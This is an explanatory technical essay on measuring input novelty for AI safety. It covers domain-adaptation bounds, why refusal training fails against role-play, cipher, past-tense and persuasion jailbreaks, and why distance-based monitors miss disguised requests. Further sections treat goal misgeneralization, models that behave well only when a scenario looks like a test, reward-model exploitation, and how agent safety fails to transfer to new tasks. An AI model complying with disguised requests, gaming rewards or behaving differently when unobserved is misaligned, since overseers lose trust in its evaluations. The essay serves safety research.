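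Estimating λ requires the right answers for the new inputs, which are usually unavailable. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable".

Training a representation in which old and new inputs look alike can reduce D but raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which old inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and new inputs from 1 to 2. The right answer is "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 and "no" elsewhere, so one simple rule is correct on both sets and λ is 0. The representation adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so any distance between the two distributions, including D, is 0. But "yes" is now right for old inputs above 0.5 and for new inputs below 0.5. Any rule that gets a point right for the old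 inputs gets it wrong for the new ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and λ rises to 1.

A novelty score computed after this transformation would be no higher for the new inputs than for the old ones, but a model with no errors on the old inputs would get every new one wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that discarding information to make two distributions match can add an unobservable error. A small distance in a representation is therefore reassuring only if the representation has kept the information the right answer depends on.

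### Why refusal training fails on disguised requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, used the bound to explain why refusal training often fails against jailbreaks. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. In the bound, plainly worded harmful requests were the old distribution and four kinds of disguised request were the new ones.

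Their alternative, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains a model to reason about a request before responding. GPT-4o first writes example reasoning under guidelines to explore several approaches, rate how safe its reasoning is and revise its answer accordingly. Other models discard examples that don't follow the guidelines or don't end in a refusal. Training then omits the guidelines from the prompt, so that the model learns to reason this way without them.

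The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Type of request | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretended cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Refusal training on more data didn't reliably help. The full set reduced the 8B model's compliance with plainly worded requests, like those in training, to 3.5%, from 7.5% with a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. But compliance rose on some new kinds of request, from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play and from 50% to 58% for the cipher.

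Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the divergence term. They reduced the models' activations at four layers to a few principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and plotted them. After training on direct refusals, plainly harmful requests were well separated from helpful ones, but disguised harmful requests were mixed in with the helpful ones. After training with reasoning, almost all the harmful requests were separate from the helpful ones, and the disguised requests were closer to the plainly harmful ones.

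The paper describes the divergence as large for direct refusals and smaller for reasoning, but it only plots the divergence and doesn't estimate D or even an average distance between the groups. Two groups that overlap in a plot may be far apart in the thousands of directions the plot leaves out. The bound also can't show that a larger divergence caused the failures, because it only limits how many failures there can be.

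The separation between harmful and helpful requests in the plots doesn't closely match the failure rates either. Two other methods, which train the internal representations directly, produced a similar separation. But on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reasoning model complied with 26% of the persuasion prompts, while the models trained with the other two methods complied with 4% and 2%.

In another experiment, they sampled many responses to each request and counted an attack as successful only if none of the responses was safe. With 64 samples, the refusal-trained 8B model's failure rate on role-play fell from 45.5% to 5%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse but didn't use it consistently. However, a model that refused at random 5% of the time would have a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts. The result shows that the model could refuse, but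 that isn't enough evidence to conclude that it already had the knowledge it needed.

### When the score and the failure share a cause

If the plots are roughly right, distance-based monitoring has a serious problem. The disguised requests lie among the helpful ones, which are part of the training data. A monitor that used the distance to the nearest class, as *AdaptiveGuard* does, would therefore score the disguised requests as familiar and miss them. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's compliance to this same overlap.

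A distance computed from a model's internal features can be small for the very inputs on which safety training fails. Developers worry that safety training will teach a model to rely on the wrong features, such as a request's style of wording instead of its dangerous purpose. A dangerous request in a different style would then have much the same features as a harmless one, so the model would comply and the measured distance from the training data would be small. A monitor that missed 10% of new inputs at random could still be useful, but one that missed mostly the inputs on which the model fails would give false reassurance.

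The overlap may be only partial, because activations contain many features besides those that determine refusal, and an input can be unusual in some of them while the model treats it as harmless. This may be why adding distance helped Feng and colleagues' monitor catch more jailbreaks. Another option is to compute the distance from a different model's activations, since the two models are less likely to have the same gaps. But Feng and colleagues found that activations from their trained monitor worked better than those from a model that had only been pretrained, so using a separate model may make detection less accurate.

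A model's activations can contain the information needed to recognize a harmful request even when the model complies with it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three language models that no longer reliably refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In one test, the models complied with nearly all the harmful requests, but simple classifiers trained on their activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers.

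A change to the model was the cause in this case, so the result doesn't show what happens when an unchanged model receives an unfamiliar request. The researchers also trained new classifiers for each version of each model, so the original safety mechanism may have changed even though the information remained. Still, a model can comply with a familiar request even when the request's harmfulness is easy to read from the activations. A developer could catch some of these cases by using the activations to detect when the model is complying with a harmful request. That check requires labelled examples of harm and doesn't measure novelty.

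## Novelty as what the training data leave undetermined

The divergence D in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem measures a shift by comparing how often pairs of rules disagree on old and new inputs. The same idea can define the novelty of a single query as the extent to which rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers to it. If all such rules give the same answer, the training data determine that answer, however far the query lies from them.

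Suppose the right answer for each of the eight points on the circle is 1. The rule "always answer 1" fits all of them, and so does "answer with the squared distance from the origin", because every point lies at distance 1. The two rules give 1 and 0 at the centre query, a difference of 1, and 1 and 1.21 at the edge query, a difference of 0.21. The centre query is newer by this measure because the rules differ more there.

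But many other rules fit too. If r is the distance from the origin, every rule of the form

1 + c(r² − 1)

gives 1 at all eight points, whatever the number c. With c = 1,000, the answers are −999 at the centre query and 211 at the edge query, so two such rules can disagree by any amount at either query. The ranking isn't safe either. The rule 1 + r²(r² − 1) also fits the data, and it differs from "always answer 1" by 0 at the centre query and 0.25 at the edge query. Without a restriction on the allowed rules, the data determine the answers at the reference points and nothing else.

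### What each restriction implies

The table shows how far the allowed rules can disagree under different restrictions. The row with noise gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest possible difference.

| Rules allowed | Disagreement at the centre query | Disagreement at the edge query | Newer query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "always 1" and squared distance | 1 | 0.21 | Centre |
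| Answers that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | 2 | 0.2 | Centre |
| Linear rules, exact training answers | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Linear rules, training answers with noise of size 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Edge |
| Any rule | Unlimited | Unlimited | Neither |

Two of the earlier scores reappear here. If answers can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the answer at the centre query can be anything from 0 to 2, because the nearest data are 1 away. The disagreement is therefore 2, twice the nearest-neighbour distance.

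Linear rules have the form a + bx + cy, and only "always 1" fits all eight points exactly, so even a query at (1,000, 0) is settled. If the training answers contain random errors, however, linear rules fitted to different samples will differ. By a standard result in statistics, the standard deviation of their predictions at a query q is

σ √[(1 + M(q)²) / n],

where σ is the size of the noise, n the number of examples and M the Mahalanobis distance. Ranking queries by Mahalanobis distance therefore amounts to ranking them by how much linear rules fitted to noisy data would disagree. Nearest-neighbour distance suits answers that change gradually. Neither assumption obviously describes refusals, which can flip when a user changes a few words.

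### Extrapolation uncertainty

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, turned this kind of disagreement into a formal quantity, extrapolation uncertainty:

U(δ) = max |f(x) − g(x)|,

over all inputs x within distance δ of the support (the region to which the training distribution gives any probability) and all pairs of allowed rules f and g that agree everywhere on the support. They show that U is 0 for linear rules and 2Lδ for rules whose answers change by at most L per unit of distance. For rules that never decrease, it is infinite. Between two data points, such a rule has to stay between their two answers, but past the last data point it can climb as fast as it likes.

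Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the definition to language models in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. The distance between two prompts can be the number of tokens that differ. The disagreement between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of possible next tokens, so it can't exceed 1. If one model assigns 95% to the tokens that could begin a refusal and another assigns them 5%, the two disagree by at least 0.9.

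Cen and colleagues propose to reduce this uncertainty by randomly altering the prompt before the model predicts each token, both in training and in use. Suppose the alteration replaces each token with a random one with probability β. They prove that, whatever the underlying model,

U(δ) ≤ 2(1 − β)δ.

U is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1. This requires β to be above 0.5 for prompts that differ from the training data in one token, and above 0.95 for prompts that differ in ten. At these values, models disagree less because most of the prompt has no effect on their outputs.

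Agreement also doesn't imply accuracy. If squared distance is the true rule on the circle, allowing only linear rules removes all disagreement, but the remaining rule is wrong by 1 at the centre query.

One of Cen and colleagues' simulations has a similar problem. They invented a language by drawing the next-token probabilities for each token independently at random, then tested models on tokens that never appeared in training. Their method reduced the error when the vocabulary was large. But the training data contained no information about what follows the missing tokens, so the improvement can only have come from a better default guess.

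### Bounds for a single query

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, calculate how high or low the true answer to a query could be. In the simplest version, they assume the slope of the true rule in any direction stays within the range of slopes found where there are data. In a variant, they make the same assumption about curvature.

For example, suppose the data run up to x = 2, where the answer is 5, and that within the data the answer rises by between 1 and 3 for each unit of x. At x = 3, the answer must then lie between 6 and 8. Every data point gives its own pair of bounds, and the method keeps the tightest. The novelty score is the gap between the bounds, measured in units of noise:

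S(x) = (upper bound − lower bound) / (standard deviation of the noise).

With a noise level of 0.5, the score at x = 3 is 4. If the slope had been exactly 2 throughout the data, both bounds would be 7 and the score would be 0. Pfister and Bühlmann recommend caution when the score is above 1, because the uncertainty from extrapolating may then exceed the noise.

They argue that distance to the nearest observation can be a poor guide when the data have many coordinates. If the answer depends only on the first coordinate, changing the others doesn't widen the bounds, so a query far from all the data can still score 0. The angle-only model in the previous section gave the edge query a distance of 0 for a similar reason. Here, though, there is an explicit assumption that the other coordinates remain irrelevant outside the data, and a developer can question it.

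For safety training, it is questionable to assume that behavior changes no more steeply on new inputs than in the training data. A jailbreak that turns a refusal into compliance with one extra sentence is a very steep change. If nothing in the training data changes that steeply, the method's bounds for the jailbreak will be narrow and wrong.

### Goals that agree during training

An agent may learn a rule that amounts to pursuing a goal, and two goals can call for the same behaviour throughout training. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner"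 earn nearly the same reward.

The paper calls the intended goal the true goal and the other one the proxy goal, and it classifies mazes by whether they separate the two:

- In a **non-distinguishing** maze, every optimal way to pursue the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a **distinguishing** maze, some optimal way to pursue the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a set amount C.

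A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing mazes make up a larger share of deployment (β) than of training (α). The shift is worrying when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that always heads for the corner can have zero loss in non-distinguishing mazes and loses at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In practice, training stops at an agent whose average loss is within some ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the corner-seeking agent, which may lose more than βC on average in deployment.

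The two goals can therefore differ slightly in how well they fit the training data, as long as the difference is too small for training to distinguish them. This means a query can be undetermined even if the training data include a few inputs like it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to let an adversary choose training mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than the best possible agent would. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese. They prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, however the mix of available mazes changes.

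They tested this on three maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training needed about 10% in the corner task and in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the third task, where the cheese lay on a dish in training and away from it afterwards, 1% was enough.

All the regret-based methods worked in the corner task at a 1% share, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest method combined a maze-editing adversary with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, and was robust at every positive share tested. But with an estimate from experience in place of the exact calculation, the same adversary did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests. Developers also need access to situations that separate the goals, and need to reward the agent correctly in them.

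Distance from the training mazes would be a poor guide to which mazes are risky. Moving the cheese changes only a few squares of a 15-by-15 grid, while rearranging the walls can change most of them. Yet a mouse that has learned the wrong goal can still succeed in a maze with new walls if the cheese is in the corner.

### Familiar in every respect but one

The same problem occurs when a network learns to recognise forks. Suppose its training photographs show forks with three or five tines, made of many materials and seen from many angles. A four-tined fork falls between the training examples, while a six-tined fork has more tines than any of them, even though its material and the camera angle are familiar.

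The rules "at least three tines" and "three to five tines" both fit the training data. Both include the four-tined fork, but only the first includes the six-tined one. "An odd number of tines" also fits the data, and it excludes both forks. Although the data allow this rule, a network is unlikely to learn it because of the network's own bias toward some rules over others. So even when a query is surrounded by training data, its answer is determined only if we can rely on that bias.

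Safety training may have similar gaps. It might cover many subjects and writing styles but only low-stakes decisions. An agent able to delete a company's records would then face a situation that is familiar except for the stakes. Developers could broaden the training by adding examples of high-stakes decisions and by varying incidental details so that the model learns to ignore them. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded with tool definitions that the task didn't require, which suggests that varying incidental details can help.

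It is hard to know which dimensions to vary when broadening the training data, and nobody has a list of them for text. For example, a set of training examples meant to teach honesty may fit "be honest" and "be honest when someone could check" equally well, and developers may not think of the difference.

The island analogy is also misleading because an island is two-dimensional. A short step from a bay in a random direction has a fair chance of reaching land on a flat map, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it almost certainly leads farther out to sea. Extending the training data's coverage by 10% along each of three dimensions increases its volume by 33%, but doing so along each of 100 dimensions multiplies it by about 14,000. Broadening the training data is therefore practical only if developers can identify the few dimensions that matter.

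Invented high-stakes scenarios can also look artificial. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. If every training scenario looks like a test, the policies "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" fit the data equally well, and adding more scenarios of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

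### The same questions under two labels

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small example in which training on one kind of input ruins performance on another. They put the label A or B in front of each question in a multiple-choice set, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

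They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell to zero because Alice refuses them. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

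A simple model explains the change. Treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i in training. If the whole mixture earns r̄ on average, training pushes up the parameter behind each weight in proportion to

w_i (r_i − r̄).

Alice earns more than the average on questions labelled A, so Alice's weight grows and Bob's shrinks. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains weight relative to the other. Training can therefore strengthen an initial preference between policies that its rewards do not distinguish, even if those policies behave very differently on inputs outside the training data.

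The basic pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It appeared again when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions only up to its own cutoff year. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

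The researchers built much of this result into the model. They explicitly taught the refusals, and neither Alice nor Bob answered questions under both labels, so reinforcement learning had no fully helpful policy to select. The experiment shows that training can select between policies a model already has, but not that ordinary training produces such policies, and the paper presents its models as existence proofs. The models are still a hard case for novelty scores, because the prompts differ by one letter while accuracy differs by 63 percentage points.

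### Comparing several training runs

Nobody can list all the rules that fit a language model's training data. A practical substitute is to train several models on the same data with different random seeds, which set such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. To score a query by how much the models disagree about refusing it:

1. Train several models that differ only in their seeds.
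2. Check that they do about equally well on ordinary held-out requests.
3. Give each model the query many times and record how often it refuses.
4. Use the spread of the refusal rates as the novelty score.

Models that look equivalent on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that arbitrary choices such as the random seed could change a model's stress-test results without affecting its results on ordinary test data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech-recognition model. On new recordings from a familiar collection, their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the familiar collection did worst.

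Shen and Meinshausen, for example, trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings. Ten runs with different starting weights gave similar predictions within that range and widely scattered ones above it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that training runs of language models come to agree more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones.

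Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, while models from separate runs differ noticeably. Varying only the seeds used after pretraining therefore understates how much models disagree. Developers may be tempted to do this because repeating the pretraining of a large model is expensive.

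### When every run makes the same mistake

Disagreement between runs reveals only the errors that differ between them. Suppose model i's error on a query is

b + e_i,

where b is the same for every model and e_i varies from run to run. Comparing the models reveals the spread of the e_i but nothing about b. Averaging their answers has the same limitation, since the e_i tend to cancel while b remains.

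Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, can share errors. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so developers sometimes combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this helped, and that groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than groups that differed only in later training. But some exploits still worked because all the reward models in a group made similar errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that training on a large enough group of reward models approaches the ideal result if their errors are unbiased, but not if they share errors.

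Models can share an error because they share a learning method. Shen and Meinshausen note that models built from decision trees typically repeat the nearest training value for any input beyond the data. Several such models would probably agree closely about a very distant input, but their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. Similarly, if every run of the maze experiment produced a mouse that runs to the corner, all the mice would still run there when the cheese is elsewhere.

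Models can also share an error because of their training data. However many models were trained on the mislabelled preference data that Kumar and colleagues examined, they could all learn to comply with the same harmful requests, and the disagreement score for those requests would then be close to zero.

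## Agents: novelty in tasks and in long runs

An agent's actions partly determine its later inputs. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file may then read an error message unlike anything in its training data, and its response to that message affects what it reads next. Developers of a chat model can collect prompts from users and compare them with the training data. To do the same for an agent, they would also have to predict what the agent will do.

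### Steps, trajectories and tasks

A developer can score novelty for each step, for a whole trajectory or for the task. Step scores are the simplest, since the developer can use any of the earlier scores to compare the agent's latest input with its training inputs. But even when new steps are rare, a long run can be likely to contain one. If 1% of steps are new and steps are independent, 87% of 200-step runs contain at least one new step (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

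False alarms add up in the same way. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary steps would raise an alarm in 87% of ordinary 200-step runs. Keeping that share to 1% would require a threshold that flags only about one ordinary step in 20,000, which would miss many new steps.

Steps usually aren't independent, because an agent that opens an unfamiliar program tends to stay in it for a while. If 1% of all steps were still new but they came in blocks of 20, a 200-step run would have ten blocks, and only about 10% of runs would contain a new one. A developer therefore has to measure the share of runs that contain new steps directly.

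Almost every long trajectory is new if only an exact match counts as familiar. An agent with 50 kinds of action can combine them into about 10¹⁷ different sequences of ten. A trajectory score therefore has to summarise the steps. Taking the highest step score lets one odd step decide the result, while averaging dilutes unusual steps, as perplexity does. Summing the scores of the last few steps is a compromise between the two. None of these summaries would detect the agent that archives customer records and uploads them to a stranger's server, since each of its steps is ordinary. Detecting it requires a representation of the whole history, such as the activations at the latest token.

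Task scores compare the agent's instructions with the tasks in its training data. A developer can compute them before the agent acts and use them to decide whether it should start without supervision. They can't reflect what happens later, such as a visit to a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions.

### How one mistake leads to others

The standard theory of errors over long runs comes from imitation learning, in which a learner trains on demonstrations to copy an expert's actions. The demonstrations include only situations the expert reached. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never reached, where it is more likely to make another.

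Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which they credit to earlier work by two of them. Suppose the learner differs from the expert on a share ε of steps in the expert's situations, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over a run of T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

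T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the number of mistakes can grow with the square of a run's length. In a run of T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.001, the average is 4.9 wrong steps in a run of 100, 19 in a run of 200 and 71 in a run of 400, so each doubling of the length nearly quadruples the number. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

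The growth is slower if the learner can recover. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, teaches it to do so:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The reference set then includes situations that result from the learner's own mistakes, so those situations are no longer new. Suppose the learner has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Over T steps, the learner's errors then add at most uTε. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this bound is 0.6.

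Quadratic growth also depends on how the learner trains. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. They proved that the reward the learner loses relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one network for every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed range, the loss in reward need not grow with T.

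The improvement is possible because the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration, which limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. The average error per step gives a weaker limit, which grows with T. Quadratic growth can return when the expert acts partly at random. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

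Robots can do much worse, because they choose from a continuous range of movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Any learner that copies the expert closely enough will destabilise one of them. A learner that did nothing would keep both stable, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

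This result applies to learners whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, apart from a fixed amount of noise. The exponential growth can be avoided by planning several actions at once or by using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. Language-model agents choose among discrete tokens, and in that setting the growth is at most polynomial.

In all these results, the environment is the same in training and in use, so only the learner's own mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations. The condition about recovery is probably the most important for safety, because an agent can fix some mistakes, such as misreading a file, but not others, such as emailing confidential records to the wrong person.

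### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well than skill

A task can also be new from the start. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that agents can find it harder to transfer safe behaviour to new tasks than to transfer the ability to do them. They think this is because the safe way to do a task changes more abruptly from one task to the next than the way to do it when safety is ignored.

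They measure abruptness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that an output can change per unit change of input:

Lip(f) = max ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖, over all pairs of different inputs a and b.

The rules in the previous section were limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that their answers change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If a new task is at distance 0.1 from a training task, the right behaviour then differs by at most 0.1. With a constant of 20, it could differ by up to 2.

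One of the safety rules in their experiments requires an agent to warn the user before entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. An agent that ignores the rule types a nine-digit number the same way it types a ten-digit one. Removing one digit hardly changes the request, but it changes the correct next action from typing the number to warning the user.

Their theorem concerns a much simpler agent, which steers a system described by a list of numbers x, called its state. At each step,

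next state = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of departure from zero, and another fixed matrix, R, sets the penalty for large actions. The agent multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q) to get its action. For an agent that ignores safety, K_unsafe(Q) gives the best average result when disturbances are random. For a safe agent, K_safe(Q) gives the best result under the worst possible disturbances of limited total size.

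Slutzky and colleagues proved that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a state in one step, and ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are defined in the same way. The number α is at most 1, and it is highest when A and B have their strongest effects in the same direction and R penalizes actions in that direction the least.

The theorem assumes that the system settles quickly enough without control. It also assumes that the matrices A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A third, technical assumption rules out some cases in which A or D has no effect in the direction that determines α.

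In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, so c was 0.243/‖A‖. With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe agent's constant must be at least 4.9 times the other agent's. With ‖A‖ = 0.3, it must be at least 0.81 times the other agent's, so the theorem does not establish that safety is harder. The guarantee is strongest when ‖A‖ is small, which is when the system returns to zero with little action from an ordinary agent. However, Slutzky and colleagues consistently estimated the ratio to be above 1 in simulations, including for random systems that broke the assumptions.

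### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

They then trained student agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and compared each student's errors on training tasks with its errors on new ones.

The first student controlled a system like the one in the theorem, with a ten-dimensional state, and trained on 80% of 1,000 tasks. The second flew a small simulated drone to target positions, training on 30 targets and testing on ten others. One safe teacher for the drone avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another handled pushes of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

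The third student was Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, which operated customer-management software through a simulated browser. A typical task was to create an account with a given name, phone number and state. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. The rules required it, for example, to flag invalid phone numbers and to warn the user before saving personal data or creating a contact with neither a phone number nor an email address. The student trained on demonstrations of 24 tasks, without seeing the rules, and was tested on six other tasks.

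For the first two students, the error in the table is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions, divided by the teacher's squared action. For the language model, it is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Student | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.3% |
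| Drone | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Drone | Withstands pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Language model | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On familiar tasks, students made similar errors whether their teacher was safe or unsafe. These errors were large for the language model and small for the other students. On new tasks, the language model's error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the unsafe one. But the safe teacher was sometimes harder to imitate even on familiar tasks. In a version of the first experiment where the state had 20 numbers and the student learned the matrix K(Q) itself, the student's error on training tasks was 1.9% with the safe teacher and 0.5% with the unsafe one.

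A warning worded differently from the teacher's counts as a mistake, just as a missing warning does, so the language model's error isn't a count of safety violations. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps across its demonstrations and the other teacher took 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's steps were extra ones the rules required. Errors on these steps alone could account for most of the 9.5-point rise, but the published figures don't separate missing warnings from reworded ones.

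The student also had to infer the rules from demonstrations, while the teacher could read them. Developers often put rules in an agent's prompt, but the experiment doesn't test whether that would close the gap. Slutzky and colleagues also didn't estimate a Lipschitz constant for the language-model task, so abrupt changes in the right behaviour are a plausible but unestablished cause of the gap.

The paper lists several of its own limits. It studies only imitation, and other kinds of safety training might transfer better. The theorem covers only linear systems and only safety against disturbances, not the avoidance of forbidden states. It also compares Lipschitz constants instead of errors on new tasks, and relies on earlier research to connect the two. The 1B student, chosen because it is openly available, is far smaller than the models companies deploy as agents.

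Safety has also failed to transfer in agents trained without imitation. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms that learn by trial and error to manage simulated patients' diabetes under safety constraints. Policies that met the constraints in training frequently broke them on new patients. A filter that predicted the effects of each action and blocked unsafe ones largely restored safety. For strong algorithms, it also increased the time that patients' glucose stayed in the target range by 13% to 14%.

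### Weighing distance by how fast the right behaviour changes

Both language-model students faced the same six new tasks, so a novelty score that compares task descriptions would give both the same values. But the new tasks barely affected one student and clearly affected the other, so tasks with the same novelty score can harm safety without harming competence.

A better warning score might multiply the distance by an estimate of how fast the right behaviour changes nearby. A developer could estimate that rate from pairs of similar training examples by dividing the difference in right behaviour by the distance between the inputs. Slutzky and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants this way for their linear systems, taking the largest ratio over thousands of tasks.

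For a language-model agent, the developer would first need a measure of how different two behaviours are. It would have to treat "save the record" and "warn the user, then save the record" as far apart, even though most of the actions are the same. The estimate would also be too low wherever the training data lack examples on both sides of an abrupt change. If every phone number in training had ten digits, the data would not show that a nine-digit number calls for a different response. Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds fail on jailbreaks for the same reason.

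### Does distance predict failure in robots?

Robotics researchers often measure novelty in a model's internal representations during a run, and they can check afterwards whether the run went wrong. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns by trial and error to insert a USB connector into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Before each action, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a later violation and how uncertain that estimate is. If either is above its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over.

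Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged cables, then measured how much the critic's inputs had changed by computing the Mahalanobis distance of its internal features from those in familiar runs. The distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and was above 8.5 in the changed ones. A threshold of 5 would therefore have detected the shift easily, but it would have flagged all the changed runs, both safe and unsafe. They used the distance only to describe the size of the shift and did not test whether it was higher in unsafe runs than in safe ones.

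The critic became less reliable after the shift. It detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions and 57% in changed ones, while the share of safe runs it correctly did not flag rose from 86% to 91%. A critic that raises fewer alarms in unfamiliar conditions could falsely reassure developers.

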